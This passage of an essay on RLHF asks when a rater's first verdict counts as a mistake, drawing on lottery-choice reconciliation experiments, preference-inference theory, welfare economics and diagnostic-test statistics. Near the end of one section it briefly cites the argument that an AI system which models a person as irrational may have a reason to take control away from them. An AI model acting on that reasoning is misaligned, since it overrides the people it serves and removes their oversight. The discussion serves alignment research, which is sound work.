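Participants then chose between lotteries. Many of the questions came from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules, and participants broke them too. Asking for a rule didn't make participants more likely to follow it. They broke rules they had asked for in 30% of the relevant questions and rules they had declined in 24%, a difference that could be chance.

In the last stage, which is the reconciliation, the computer showed each conflict between a rule and a choice on one screen. It pointed out in neutral words that the rule would have chosen differently. Participants could change the lottery choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Across 468 conflicts over the standard rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict standing in 37%. The results varied a lot from rule to rule:

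| Rule, in plain words | Wanted the rule | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a third gamble doesn't change the choice between two | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Take a gamble that is at least as likely as the other to beat any given sum | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C (transitivity) | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing both gambles with the same third one doesn't change the choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
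| Replacing a part that both gambles share doesn't change the choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| The same question gets the same choice | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

(In the remaining cases, people made other changes, most of which left a conflict.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistaken choices and the 13% as mistakes about the rule. They are cautious about the 37% because some participants may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time a rule came up and 40% the last time. That difference could be chance, but in another version of the experiment, with more conflicts to review, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

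A researcher who assumed the rules were right would have recorded 468 mistaken choices, but the people who made them took back fewer than half.

### A cycle with three ways out

Herweg and colleagues give a set of gambles that shows what a person has to decide during reconciliation. The payoffs are in euros:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble B | 14 | 14 | 3 |
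| Gamble C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose someone chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Each choice has a sensible motive, which is to avoid the outcome they would most regret. Choosing A over B risks getting 5 when B would have paid 14. Choosing B over C risks getting 3 when C would have paid 9. Choosing C over A risks getting 9 when A would have paid 24. In an earlier experiment with half these amounts in pounds, 21 people in 100 made this cycle of choices.

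Now suppose the same person had asked for the transitivity rule. Since they chose C over B and B over A, the rule chooses C over A, but they chose A. Changing any one of the three choices would remove the conflict. The obvious change, choosing C over A, gives the ranking C, B, A. Choosing A over B gives A, C, B, and choosing B over C gives B, A, C. Each correction makes a different gamble the favourite. The person could also decide that avoiding regret matters more than transitivity and drop the rule.

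So if the person keeps the rule, at least one of the three choices was a mistake, and we can know this without any outside fact about which gamble is best. But we can't know which choice was wrong until the person tells us. Likewise, when a rater's naive verdict conflicts with their assisted one, the conflict doesn't show a developer that the naive verdict is wrong.

In standard RLHF, nobody asks raters whether their first verdict was a mistake. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent a rater who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If the training data contains equal numbers of each choice, the best fit scores all three answers the same. If asked, the rater might have resolved the cycle by picking a favourite, or might have defended all three choices.

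### Six rules, or two?

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. They reproduced every main result but objected to the statistics. The original analysis treated conflicts as independent even when one person supplied several, and it gave more weight to rules that had more lottery questions. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this where they could. With all six rules together, they found that people changed their choices to fit the standard rule more often than others did to fit its reversed control. When they tested each rule separately, they found this for only two, transitivity and the rule about adding a third gamble.

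People may still regard breaking the other four rules as a mistake. The comparison needs people who wanted a control rule and then broke it, and there were very few. Participants changed their choice in 79% of conflicts with the rule about giving the same answer twice, the highest rate for any rule. That rule failed the test because only 5% of participants had wanted its control, the reversed version, which left seven conflicts for comparison. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

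A new online experiment with 451 people tested only the rule about adding a third gamble. It confirmed the original result for that rule, but the effect was smaller. People who had wanted to follow the rule then corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% among people who had wanted to follow the control rule. In the laboratory data, analysed the same way, the figures were 71% and 17%. In the online experiment, 51% of participants asked for the control rule, which makes no sense as a principle, so many of them probably weren't reading closely.

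Choices like the ones Allais put to Savage also break the mixing rule, and Bayle and colleagues consider their result for that rule consistent with Humphrey and Kruse's finding that violations survive. They suggest that people may reject the rule, or that it may be so complicated that people don't see they have broken it even when told on screen. These explanations have opposite implications for whether the choice was a mistake, but we can't tell which is right just from seeing that people left their choices unchanged.

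Results for the rule about taking the gamble with the better chances suggest that complexity matters a good deal. The rule was the most popular of the six, yet people left 49% of their conflicts with it unresolved. Herweg and colleagues found that violations of this rule depended on the layout. When they showed lotteries in formats that lined up the outcomes of the two gambles, 52% of 237 participants broke the rule at least once. When they listed each gamble's prizes from smallest to largest, none of 112 did. (Nielsen and Rehbeck also listed the prizes in order, but with gambles for which a line-by-line comparison was misleading.) The outcome-by-outcome formats may have given some people a reason to break the rule by making potential regret visible, but many people must have missed which gamble was better.

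A developer learns little when a rater stands by a verdict after a poor explanation of what is wrong with it. This could easily happen with a rater who has read two long answers and a page of pharmacology.

### When doing nothing counts as an answer

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the rules. The control rules may have made the standard ones look good by contrast, and the simple pictures didn't show why anyone might want to break them. So they left out the control rules, called the rules "choice assistants", and picked gambles in which avoiding regret is a reason to break a rule. They also let participants revise all their decisions, whether or not there was a conflict.

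On average, 61% of participants asked for each rule, compared with 85% in the original study. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes, almost the reverse of the original finding.

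Much of the reversal comes from which people each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had asked for a rule and then broken it, so people who rejected the rule from the start never reached the reconciliation screen. When Herweg and colleagues limited their data in the same way, the share of transitivity violations they classed as intentional fell from 73% to 43%.

Their own method has the opposite weakness. It counts someone who declined a rule at the beginning, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything as having broken it on purpose. In about 71% of the violations they called intentional, the person's view of the rule was the same at the end as at the beginning. Some of these people had surely considered what they did and meant it, but others may have been tired, and the data don't show which. When reconciling with raters, a developer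 would need an explicit answer such as "I have looked at this and I want to keep both", so that silence doesn't count as a considered view.

### "I made a mistake" or "I changed what I want"

Benjamin and colleagues asked people why they revised their choices. They gave 596 Cornell students imaginary choices about investing for retirement, each shown in several forms. For example, one form was a gamble with two stages, each with a 50% chance, and another was a single gamble with a 25% chance. When a student chose differently in two forms, the program showed both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students could then change either choice, both or neither.

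The program also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed. They changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the conflicting pairs. By the end of a second session, two to four weeks later, conflicts had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%.

One kind of conflict didn't become rarer, and its rate was 13.9% at the beginning and 14.2% at the end. Some students chose a different investment for age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment or had never had to consider one. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory built on rules like Savage's, this shouldn't matter. Benjamin and colleagues think that some students may really have cared about the option they had turned down. The procedure didn't reduce all departures from the theory equally, which is a point in its favour.

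When students did revise a conflicting choice, they gave these reasons:

| Reason | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| "I made a mistake when I first chose" | 45.7% |
| "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" | 38.4% |
| Some options were equally good | 9.4% |

Benjamin and colleagues count both of the first two reasons as support for the rules, because in the second case deliberation may have helped students understand their preferences. That is possible, but a student who says the questions changed what they want has not said that the first choice was wrong when they made it. If raters' reversals divided in the same way, fewer than half of the raters would agree with a developer who called every reversal a mistake.

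The experiment with secretly swapped answers suggested that people's explanations of their choices are unreliable, so these percentages are rough. A better check is whether corrections last, since students could have removed the conflicts in each session just to be tidy and ended up with different choices each time. Among students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, 72.5% of first choices and 77.7% of reconsidered choices matched across the two sessions, so reconsidering made choices a little more stable. But more than a fifth of the reconsidered choices still changed within a month, and students had more conflicts at the start of the second session than at the end of the first.

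### Pressure to agree

People may change a choice because they think the experimenter expects it. Benjamin and colleagues call this the central limitation of every method of this kind, including their own. Only about 1% of students who revised a choice said they had done it to please the experimenters, though people may not notice or admit such a motive. The pairs that already agreed are only a partial check, because the wording on those screens was different. There, students read that "you chose" one option in both questions, while on the other screens they read that they had chosen one option "but in another question" had chosen the other. Students could well take that "but" as a hint to change an answer.

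Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules, which they designed to be bad, give a rough measure of the pressure. People changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 20% of conflicts with a control rule, compared with 47% for the standard rules. Something other than obedience must therefore have led to some of the changes, but obedience or confusion could account for a good part of them.

In their follow-up with 500 people online, which focused on the mixing rule and its control, the difference disappeared. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was the standard one or its reverse. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the standard rule about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. One participant wrote that the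 choices that had conflicted with the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and had switched them all to fit the rule. That person may have found the rule wise or been glad to let something else decide.

An AI assistant could easily put more pressure on a rater than a picture of coloured circles would. Raters who find two answers hard to compare are the most likely to welcome help, and they may withdraw their first verdict because they were unsure of it rather than because they saw what was wrong with it.

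### Asking the people who wrote the labels

Researchers who build datasets for language models use a similar procedure. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators often disagree on this task, and it is hard to tell an error from a reasonable difference in reading. In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote an explanation for each label. In the second round, they judged whether each label, including their own, made sense given its explanation.

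A label counts as an error if the people who gave it no longer accept their own explanations for it. If two annotators gave different labels and each still accepts their own explanation, neither label is an error. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot must say it is an AI would probably still disagree after such a procedure, and a developer would have no reason to call any of them mistaken. An annotator who labeled carelessly would have a chance to say so. But the annotators also read one another's explanations, so some may have rejected their own label because a colleague argued better.

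A developer could do much the same with raters. In the supplement example, the rater could say in advance what they want from an answer about medicines, such as that it must never describe a dangerous combination as safe. The rater would then choose between the two answers, read the reference entry, and see their choice alongside the rule and the entry. Nearly everyone who had picked the reassuring answer would take it back, and the developer could call the first verdict a mistake by the rater's own judgment.

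In the tone example, suppose the rater has said that answers shouldn't encourage people to depend on chatbots, and has then chosen the warm answer. The rater could switch to the curt answer, narrow the rule because it was hardly meant to cover a kind sentence about moving house, or keep both the rule and the verdict and admit to being torn. The rater could also deny that there is any conflict. That wasn't possible with the gambles, because a computer can prove that a set of choices breaks the transitivity rule. The claim that the warm answer encourages dependence is a claim about the world, so nobody can prove it from the text alone, and in this case it came from the assistant. If it is false, a rater who trusts it will sincerely withdraw a verdict that had nothing wrong with it.

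If a rater states the rule after hearing the assistant's remark about dependence, the rule may be the assistant's idea. Raters would therefore need to choose their rules first, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did before they saw any lotteries. A developer could also include a few bad rules, such as "an answer should agree with the user even when the user is wrong," to see how many raters accept any rule they are offered.

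A developer learns less when a rater stands by a verdict than when the rater withdraws it. Some of Wu's participants defended choices they never made, and such people will presumably also defend careless choices they did make. So the developer should show raters the original answers again, along with a record of which one they chose, and repeat the question some weeks later.

Some conflicts between the first and assisted verdicts will remain after all this, as about a third did in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. In those cases, the rater has not called either verdict a mistake. A developer who still trains on the assisted verdict is choosing for the rater, and should record that choice as the developer's own.

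## What else could make a naive verdict a mistake?

Some raters will see that their two verdicts conflict and take back neither. A developer who still wants to call the naive verdict a mistake needs a reason that doesn't depend on the rater's agreement. The developer could collect thousands of the rater's verdicts, infer the rater's goal from them, and count a verdict as a mistake if it doesn't serve that goal. This can't work unless the developer also assumes something about how people make mistakes.

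### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved this with a simple model in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). A reward function $R$ records how much a person wants to do each thing in each situation. A planner $p$ turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

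One pairing is especially awkward. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every goal as if it were the opposite goal. A person with opposite wants and this planner does exactly what the original person does, because the two reversals cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call. Either of two opposite goals would explain her call. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and trust his confidence.

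In the supplement example, the rater picks the reassuring answer A, reads the reference entry, and switches to the warning B. These explanations all fit:

| The rater's goal | How the rater chooses | Which verdict was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | Picks whatever seems safest | The naive one |
| Agreeing with whatever they read last | Picks whatever serves the goal | Neither |
| Harmful advice | Picks whatever seems to serve the goal worst | The informed one |
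| None | Picks A before reading the entry and B after it | Neither, as there is no goal to miss |

The third explanation is absurd, but no verdict from this rater could rule it out. More data wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about probabilities. If two explanations always predict the same behaviour, no evidence can change how likely one is compared with the other.

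Choosing the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, fails here too. The strange explanations are short, because adding a few symbols to a description of the behaviour is enough to construct one. A sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the strange explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable way of measuring simplicity. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible one is more complex.

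So an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree.

The assumptions may not have to be exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a tiny error in a developer's model of human error leads to a huge error in the inferred goals. But that case requires someone to choose the person's quirks to match the data the developer collected. Under a milder condition, the error in the goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will never switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Simulations and a test with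 human data supported this more optimistic result. But Hong and colleagues assume that the data fit only one set of goals, so their result shows how precise a sensible assumption has to be without showing how to find one.

### Facts about the answer

The most widely accepted assumption is that people don't want to act on false beliefs. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a choice can go wrong. A person can misunderstand the options or their consequences, can pick something other than the best option by their own criteria, or can have the wrong criteria. They argue that evidence can establish the first, and sometimes the second, but not the third. For example, a critic might claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they care too little about their health. The critic could show that drinkers misunderstand the choice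 because they don't know the risks, or have never thought about what diabetes would do to their lives. But if someone knows all of this and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the critic has no further evidence that the choice is a mistake.

In the supplement example, the naive rater's low estimate of the risk was this kind of misunderstanding. In the tone example, if research confirmed the rater's 1% estimate of dependence, there would be no false belief left to correct, even if the assistant strongly disapproved of warmth.

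Bernheim and colleagues avoid the word "mistake." They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and goals as the person, but perfect powers of calculation, would choose differently. By that definition, a rater who had never heard of the interaction, and had no way to learn of it, may not have made an improvable choice. The rater isn't at fault, but the verdict is still wrong about which answer is safe, and the developer shouldn't train on it.

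A false belief doesn't always produce a wrong verdict either. A rater might choose the warning because they wrongly think the supplement is illegal. Bernheim and colleagues measured how often such things happen. They recruited 999 people online to choose between two bags of coloured tickets. In one set of tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, so one bag simply paid more, but people had to do some arithmetic to see which. Before choosing, some participants filled in a table of the chance and payment for each colour, which showed whether they had understood the task. These are the results per 1,000 choices:

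| | Chose the larger payment | Chose the smaller payment |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the table correctly | 745 | 27 |
| Filled in the table incorrectly | 149 | 79 |

The test missed about a quarter of the wrong choices (27 of 106). A researcher who counted every misunderstanding as a mistake would report 228 mistakes, more than twice the actual number. Bernheim and colleagues accept this because a choice that is right by luck is poor evidence of what someone wants. The same reasoning would justify discarding the verdict of a rater who failed a quiz about drug interactions, but not recording the opposite verdict, since about two-thirds of the people who failed the test in this experiment had chosen correctly.

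### What the instructions asked for

A developer can also avoid the question of what raters want by telling them what to look for. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that RLHF already works this way. Raters usually judge how well each answer follows the user's instructions, or how truthful or harmless it is, rather than which answer they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", as when a dog show judge picks the best poodle without wanting to own it.

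On this standard, a naive verdict is a mistake if it breaks the guidelines, whatever the rater wanted. If the guidelines rank accuracy above friendliness, the rater who picked the reassuring answer about the supplement made a mistake. The developer needs the drug reference to show that the answer was false, but doesn't need a theory of the rater's preferences. In the tone example, the switch to the curt answer is a mistake if the guidelines call for warmth, and the first verdict is a mistake if they call for brevity. If they don't mention tone, neither verdict breaks them.

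Guidelines can change, though, and the right verdict changes with them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told the contractors who rated answers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could have followed the instructions both times and still given opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers.

This standard measures whether raters followed the company's guidelines, but not whether those guidelines are good. A rater who correctly follows a guideline to reward confident answers will still help train an overconfident model. A developer who uses this standard should therefore describe it as the company's guidelines, correctly applied, and defend the guidelines separately.

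### What the person said mattered

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient must choose between reasonable treatments. They can check what the patient understood, but no medical fact settles how much a longer life is worth compared with fewer side effects. Many now use patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options and their likely results and help patients think about what matters to them. Researchers who evaluate these aids often test each patient's knowledge and ask about the patient's values. They count a choice as good only if the patient was well informed and the choice matched those values.

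The 2024 edition of the Cochrane review of decision aids, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, covers 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as people who had usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values, in the 21 trials that measured this. The reviewers rated the evidence for this as moderately certain. The aids also raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100. They made no detectable difference to how much people regretted their decisions, so patients don't seem to have felt the improvement afterwards, at least on that measure.

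Developers of rating assistants could learn from how these trials measure success. A decision aid isn't supposed to move patients toward or away from surgery, so researchers don't count it as working just because patients changed their minds. Developers could likewise score an assistant by how often it brings verdicts into line with what raters had said they valued, rather than by how many verdicts it reverses.

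In the supplement example, a rater who puts safety first fails this test by picking the reassuring answer. The rater would also fail by picking the warning as a guess, because the choice would not be informed.

The tone example shows how hard it can be to tell whether a choice fits a rater's values. Suppose a rater says beforehand that kindness matters 8 out of 10 and avoiding dependence 9 out of 10. A researcher who only compared the scores would conclude that the rater should pick the curt answer. But the warm answer is certain to be kind and, if the research is right, has only a 1% chance of causing dependence. Weighting each score by its probability gives 8 for the warm answer and $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$ against it. This calculation is too simple, since a score for dependence in general is a poor guide to how bad one case would be, but it shows that importance scores aren't enough to determine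 the verdict. Someone also has to judge how much each answer would affect each value.

### Respecting every choice except the faulty ones

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to do without hidden values by defining what is good for a person directly in terms of what the person chooses. They don't try to split behaviour into goals and flaws, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule out their approach.

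Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair $(X,d)$. The set $X$ contains the options, and $d$ is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. Examples include the order of the options, a default setting, or an irrelevant number that the person has just seen. They suggest distinguishing ancillary conditions from features of the options by imagining that the person hands the decision to somebody else. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses it, so it belongs to the option, whereas the moment at which the person chooses doesn't carry over in the same way, so it is an ancillary condition.

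Let $C(X,d)$ be the options that the person would be willing to choose in that situation, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be all the situations that count as evidence. Then $x$ beats $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in\mathcal{G} \text{ with } x,y\in X$$

Bernheim and Rangel proved that, under weak assumptions, this relation has no cycles. They also proved that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling the person. An analyst may leave situations out of $\mathcal{G}$, but has to give a reason. Bernheim and colleagues (2026) describe the usual reason, which is evidence that the person misunderstood the choice.

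Suppose one rater gives these verdicts:

| Situation | Supplement example | Tone example |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | Reassuring answer | Warm answer |
| Just after the reference entry or the assistant's remark | Warning | Curt answer |
| A month later | Warning | Warm answer |

If the developer counts every verdict, the relation ranks neither pair. In the supplement case, the developer can show that the unaided rater was misinformed and exclude that verdict. The remaining verdicts all favour the warning, so the relation ranks it higher. In the tone case, the developer has no evidence that the rater misunderstood anything, so all three verdicts count and the relation ranks neither answer above the other. It would favour the warm answer if the developer could show that the assistant's remark had misled the rater. It would favour the curt answer only if the developer could exclude both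 of the other verdicts.

Bernheim and Rangel expected such cases and think analysts should accept the ambiguity. They discuss someone who chooses one thing in advance and another at the last moment. Some economists trust the advance choice because the person is calmer, and others trust the later one because the person can feel what is at stake. Economists can't settle that argument from the choices alone. A developer who has to pick between a verdict given straight after a critique and one given a month later has the same problem.

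With raw verdicts, the relation would rank fewer pairs of answers as the developer collected more data, because a single contrary verdict breaks a ranking. Suppose a rater prefers one answer but picks the other by accident 2% of the time. The chance of no contrary verdict is 67% after 20 verdicts and 13% after 100. The relation applies to what a person is willing to choose, so the developer would first have to remove the accidental verdicts, and that requires a further assumption about which ones are accidental.

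Standard RLHF can't easily use a missing verdict either, because a reward model has to score everything. Recording a tie would teach the model that the warm and curt answers are equally good, which the rater never said. Leaving the pair out of the training data would represent the rater's preferences more faithfully.

### Is there a rational self inside the rater?

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences, and that this picture has no basis in psychology.

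The criticism applies directly to researchers who call every reversal a mistake. If they claim that the rater "really" preferred the curt answer all along, they assume that an inner rater had already decided how much kindness to give up for a small reduction in the risk of dependence, and that haste or ignorance hid this decision. But if the rater had never compared the two, there was no decision to hide. The supplement example doesn't require an inner rater, because the actual rater simply had a false belief.

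It is hard to accuse everyone in this field of *preference purification*. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, the three critics acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked. Bernheim and Rangel have a better defence, since they built their relation to avoid claims about hidden objectives.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which philosophers usually understand as coherence among a person's attitudes. It would be strange if people had an inner agent who reasons perfectly, but their beliefs, aims and preferences can fail to fit together without one, and purified preferences can be the ones that fit. This answers the psychological objection well. But as the cycle of three gambles showed, there can be several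 ways to make a person's choices coherent, and the developer would still have to pick one.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes a disagreement among economists. Some insist that a person's true preferences don't vary with context, and others that the person's own choices have the final say. When verdicts vary with context, a developer can't fully respect both principles. A developer who calls the naive verdict a mistake because the rater was in a hurry follows the first principle, while one who accepts both verdicts follows the second.

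### Two tempting shortcuts

A quiz catches only the misunderstandings its author thought of, so researchers have looked for tests that might detect any kind of error. Bernheim and colleagues tried two such tests in a series of experiments with more than 4,000 people. Both have obvious counterparts in rating.

One approach is to ask people how confident they are in their choices and to distrust the choices they doubt. Participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30, in tasks designed so that someone who cared only about the average payment would take the sure sum half the time. Those who were at least 50% confident took the sure sum 78% of the time, compared with 43% for those who were less confident. If low confidence were a sign of error, the mistake would be taking the gamble.

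The other shortcut is to look for the same pattern in tasks with a known right answer. When every ticket in each bag paid the same amount, people still picked the option that looked like the sure sum 64% of the time, even though it was better in only half the tasks. The pattern was plainly an error in these tasks, which suggests that caution about real gambles is an error too. So the two shortcuts give opposite results for the same choices.

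Bernheim and colleagues then asked 600 people to explain their doubts. The main reason implied a poor decision, such as not understanding the options, for only 22% of the gambles. For half, the main reason was that the option they had picked was risky, which people already know when they take a gamble. The similar pattern in the riskless tasks came mostly from people who thought those tasks involved risk. Participants whose tables showed this confusion picked the "safe" option 71% of the time, while the rest picked it 53% of the time, close to the rate that perfect arithmetic would produce. The confused participants had applied their ordinary caution to a task without risk, which doesn't show that caution is a mistake when there is risk.

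A developer could easily make the same error after seeing raters often choose a warm, false answer over a curt, true one on questions that have a known answer. The raters may like the warmth and be unable to tell that the answer is false. In that case, their choices wouldn't show that warmth clouds their judgment, or that choosing the warm answer about registering with a doctor is a mistake. The developer would need to test whether raters still favor the warm answer when they know which answer is true.

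Bernheim and colleagues think a test that wrongly rejects good choices does more harm than one that misses bad ones, because people use such tests to justify overruling others. They also stress that passing one test doesn't show a choice is sound, since it might fail another. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme version of the danger of overruling people. An AI system that models a person as irrational, and pursues only the goals it attributes to that person, can have a reason to take control away from them.

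### Standards for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target. They think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is useful evidence about those values but has no special authority. They accept that a better-informed preference can be a better guide when someone has only learned something new. But they see no sense in which a later preference is more informed than an earlier one when the person's values have changed through drift, choice or the pressure of circumstances.

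They propose that developers train AI systems to meet standards suited to each system's role, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should do what a good assistant would. They suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, respects the person's values without manipulating them, and takes other people into account.

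Any plausible standard for an assistant would forbid it to tell a user that a dangerous combination is safe. The reassuring answer therefore fails, and a verdict for it is a mistake even if every rater stands by it. The warm and curt answers about registering with a doctor might both pass, since both give the correct steps and neither manipulates anyone. People would have to argue openly for a standard that limited warmth, but an assistant's remark to a single rater can introduce such a limit without debate.

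The proposal also changes what a developer does when raters disagree, which RLHF normally treats as noise. Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer an answer with a joke in it, and the other 10 belong to the group the joke demeans. A reward model fitted to all 100 will score the answer with the joke about 2.2 higher than the plain one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the majority may be wrong about the harm here, and that the people most affected often know more about it. Depending on the standard, a developer could choose raters from the affected group, give them a veto, or put all the weight on the strongest objection. They compare this to letting copyright holders block a system that copies their stories, even though most users would enjoy it.

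Under this approach, raters who disagree about whether an answer meets an agreed standard provide evidence about the answer, and more evidence might settle the matter, while raters who disagree about what the standard should be are parties to a negotiation. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbots so differently on boundaries seem to have disagreed about the standard. Their scores could inform a discussion about whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI, but averaging the scores would settle that question without any discussion.

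Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have several answers to the worry that people may not reach agreement. Where a system hardly affects anyone outside the group using it, different groups can run different systems. Where it does affect others, they expect people to agree at least on minimal safety rules, and they think rules are easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome. Developers could also use standards that people *would* agree to if they negotiated. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this idea. It proposes that AI systems approximate the result of a full and fair negotiation with methods that need fewer resources, since negotiating every decision would take too many.

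Hypothetical agreement brings back much of the original difficulty. Nobody can observe what people would agree to after a fair discussion, just as nobody can observe what Harsanyi's fully informed person would prefer, and a developer who guesses may favour the company. Real negotiations avoid this problem, but someone still has to decide who takes part, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions for holding them do not exist yet.

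Until they exist, a developer could at least ask raters whether each answer meets a published standard and, only if both do, which one they like better. If a rater later reversed a verdict on the first question, the earlier verdict could have been a mistake, and the developer could point to the part of the standard it got wrong. A reversal on the second question would show only that the rater now likes a different acceptable answer.

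## Can a naive rater's error rate be estimated without a gold standard?

A published standard determines the right choice for many pairs of answers, but checking thousands of verdicts against it takes too long, so a developer would like another way to estimate how often naive raters are wrong. Medical researchers have statistical methods for this problem because they often lack a perfect test to compare a new one with. These methods assume that each patient either has the disease or doesn't, so we assume for now that exactly one answer in each pair is right.

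### What the reversal rate leaves open

As before, the number of reversals depends on how far the two sets of errors overlap. If naive raters choose wrongly on 20 of 100 pairs and informed raters on 10, there are 10 reversals when all the informed errors fall on pairs that naive raters also got wrong, 26 when the errors are independent (18 corrections and 8 new errors), and 30 when the errors never coincide. With two answers to choose from, a verdict reverses when exactly one of the two raters is wrong. If $n$ and $i$ are the naive and informed error rates and $b$ is the share of pairs that both get wrong, the reversal rate is

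$$d = n + i - 2b$$

The developer sees only the reversal rate $d$. A rate of 26% fits independent errors at rates of 20% and 10%, but it also fits one group of raters, naive or informed, being wrong 26% of the time and the other never being wrong. The developer can conclude only that the two error rates differ by at most 26 points and add up to at least 26%.

Calling the reversal rate the naive error rate amounts to setting $i$ to zero. Walter and Irwig, reviewing studies of medical tests, warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right, "at least relative to junior students", biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) similarly advises companies that have no accepted reference to report "percent agreement" instead of accuracy, because two tests can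 agree and both be wrong, and a disagreement doesn't show which test erred.

### Two kinds of rater and two groups of questions

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate two tests' false-positive and false-negative rates from the tests' agreements and disagreements alone. The method requires giving both tests to the same people in two populations, one with a higher rate of the disease.

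To apply this to rating, take questions about combining medicines, where one answer is a warning and the other a reassurance. One group of 100 questions concerns prescription drugs and the other concerns vitamins. The developer doesn't know how often the warning is right in either group, but can count the verdicts:

| Who chose the warning | Prescription drugs | Vitamins |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of rater | 44 | 16 |
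| Only the naive raters | 12 | 16 |
| Only the informed raters | 14 | 10 |
| Neither | 30 | 58 |

Each of the table's two columns adds up to 100, so each has three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns. Two are the shares of questions where the warning is right, $\theta_1$ for prescription drugs and $\theta_2$ for vitamins. The other four are how often each of the two kinds of rater misses a danger and how often each raises a false alarm.

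Let $J$ be 1 minus a rater's miss rate and false alarm rate, so that a perfect rater has $J = 1$ and a coin has $J = 0$. Naive raters chose the warning on 56 prescription questions and 32 vitamin questions, and informed raters on 58 and 26. If each kind of rater is equally accurate in both groups, only the difference in real dangers can explain these gaps:

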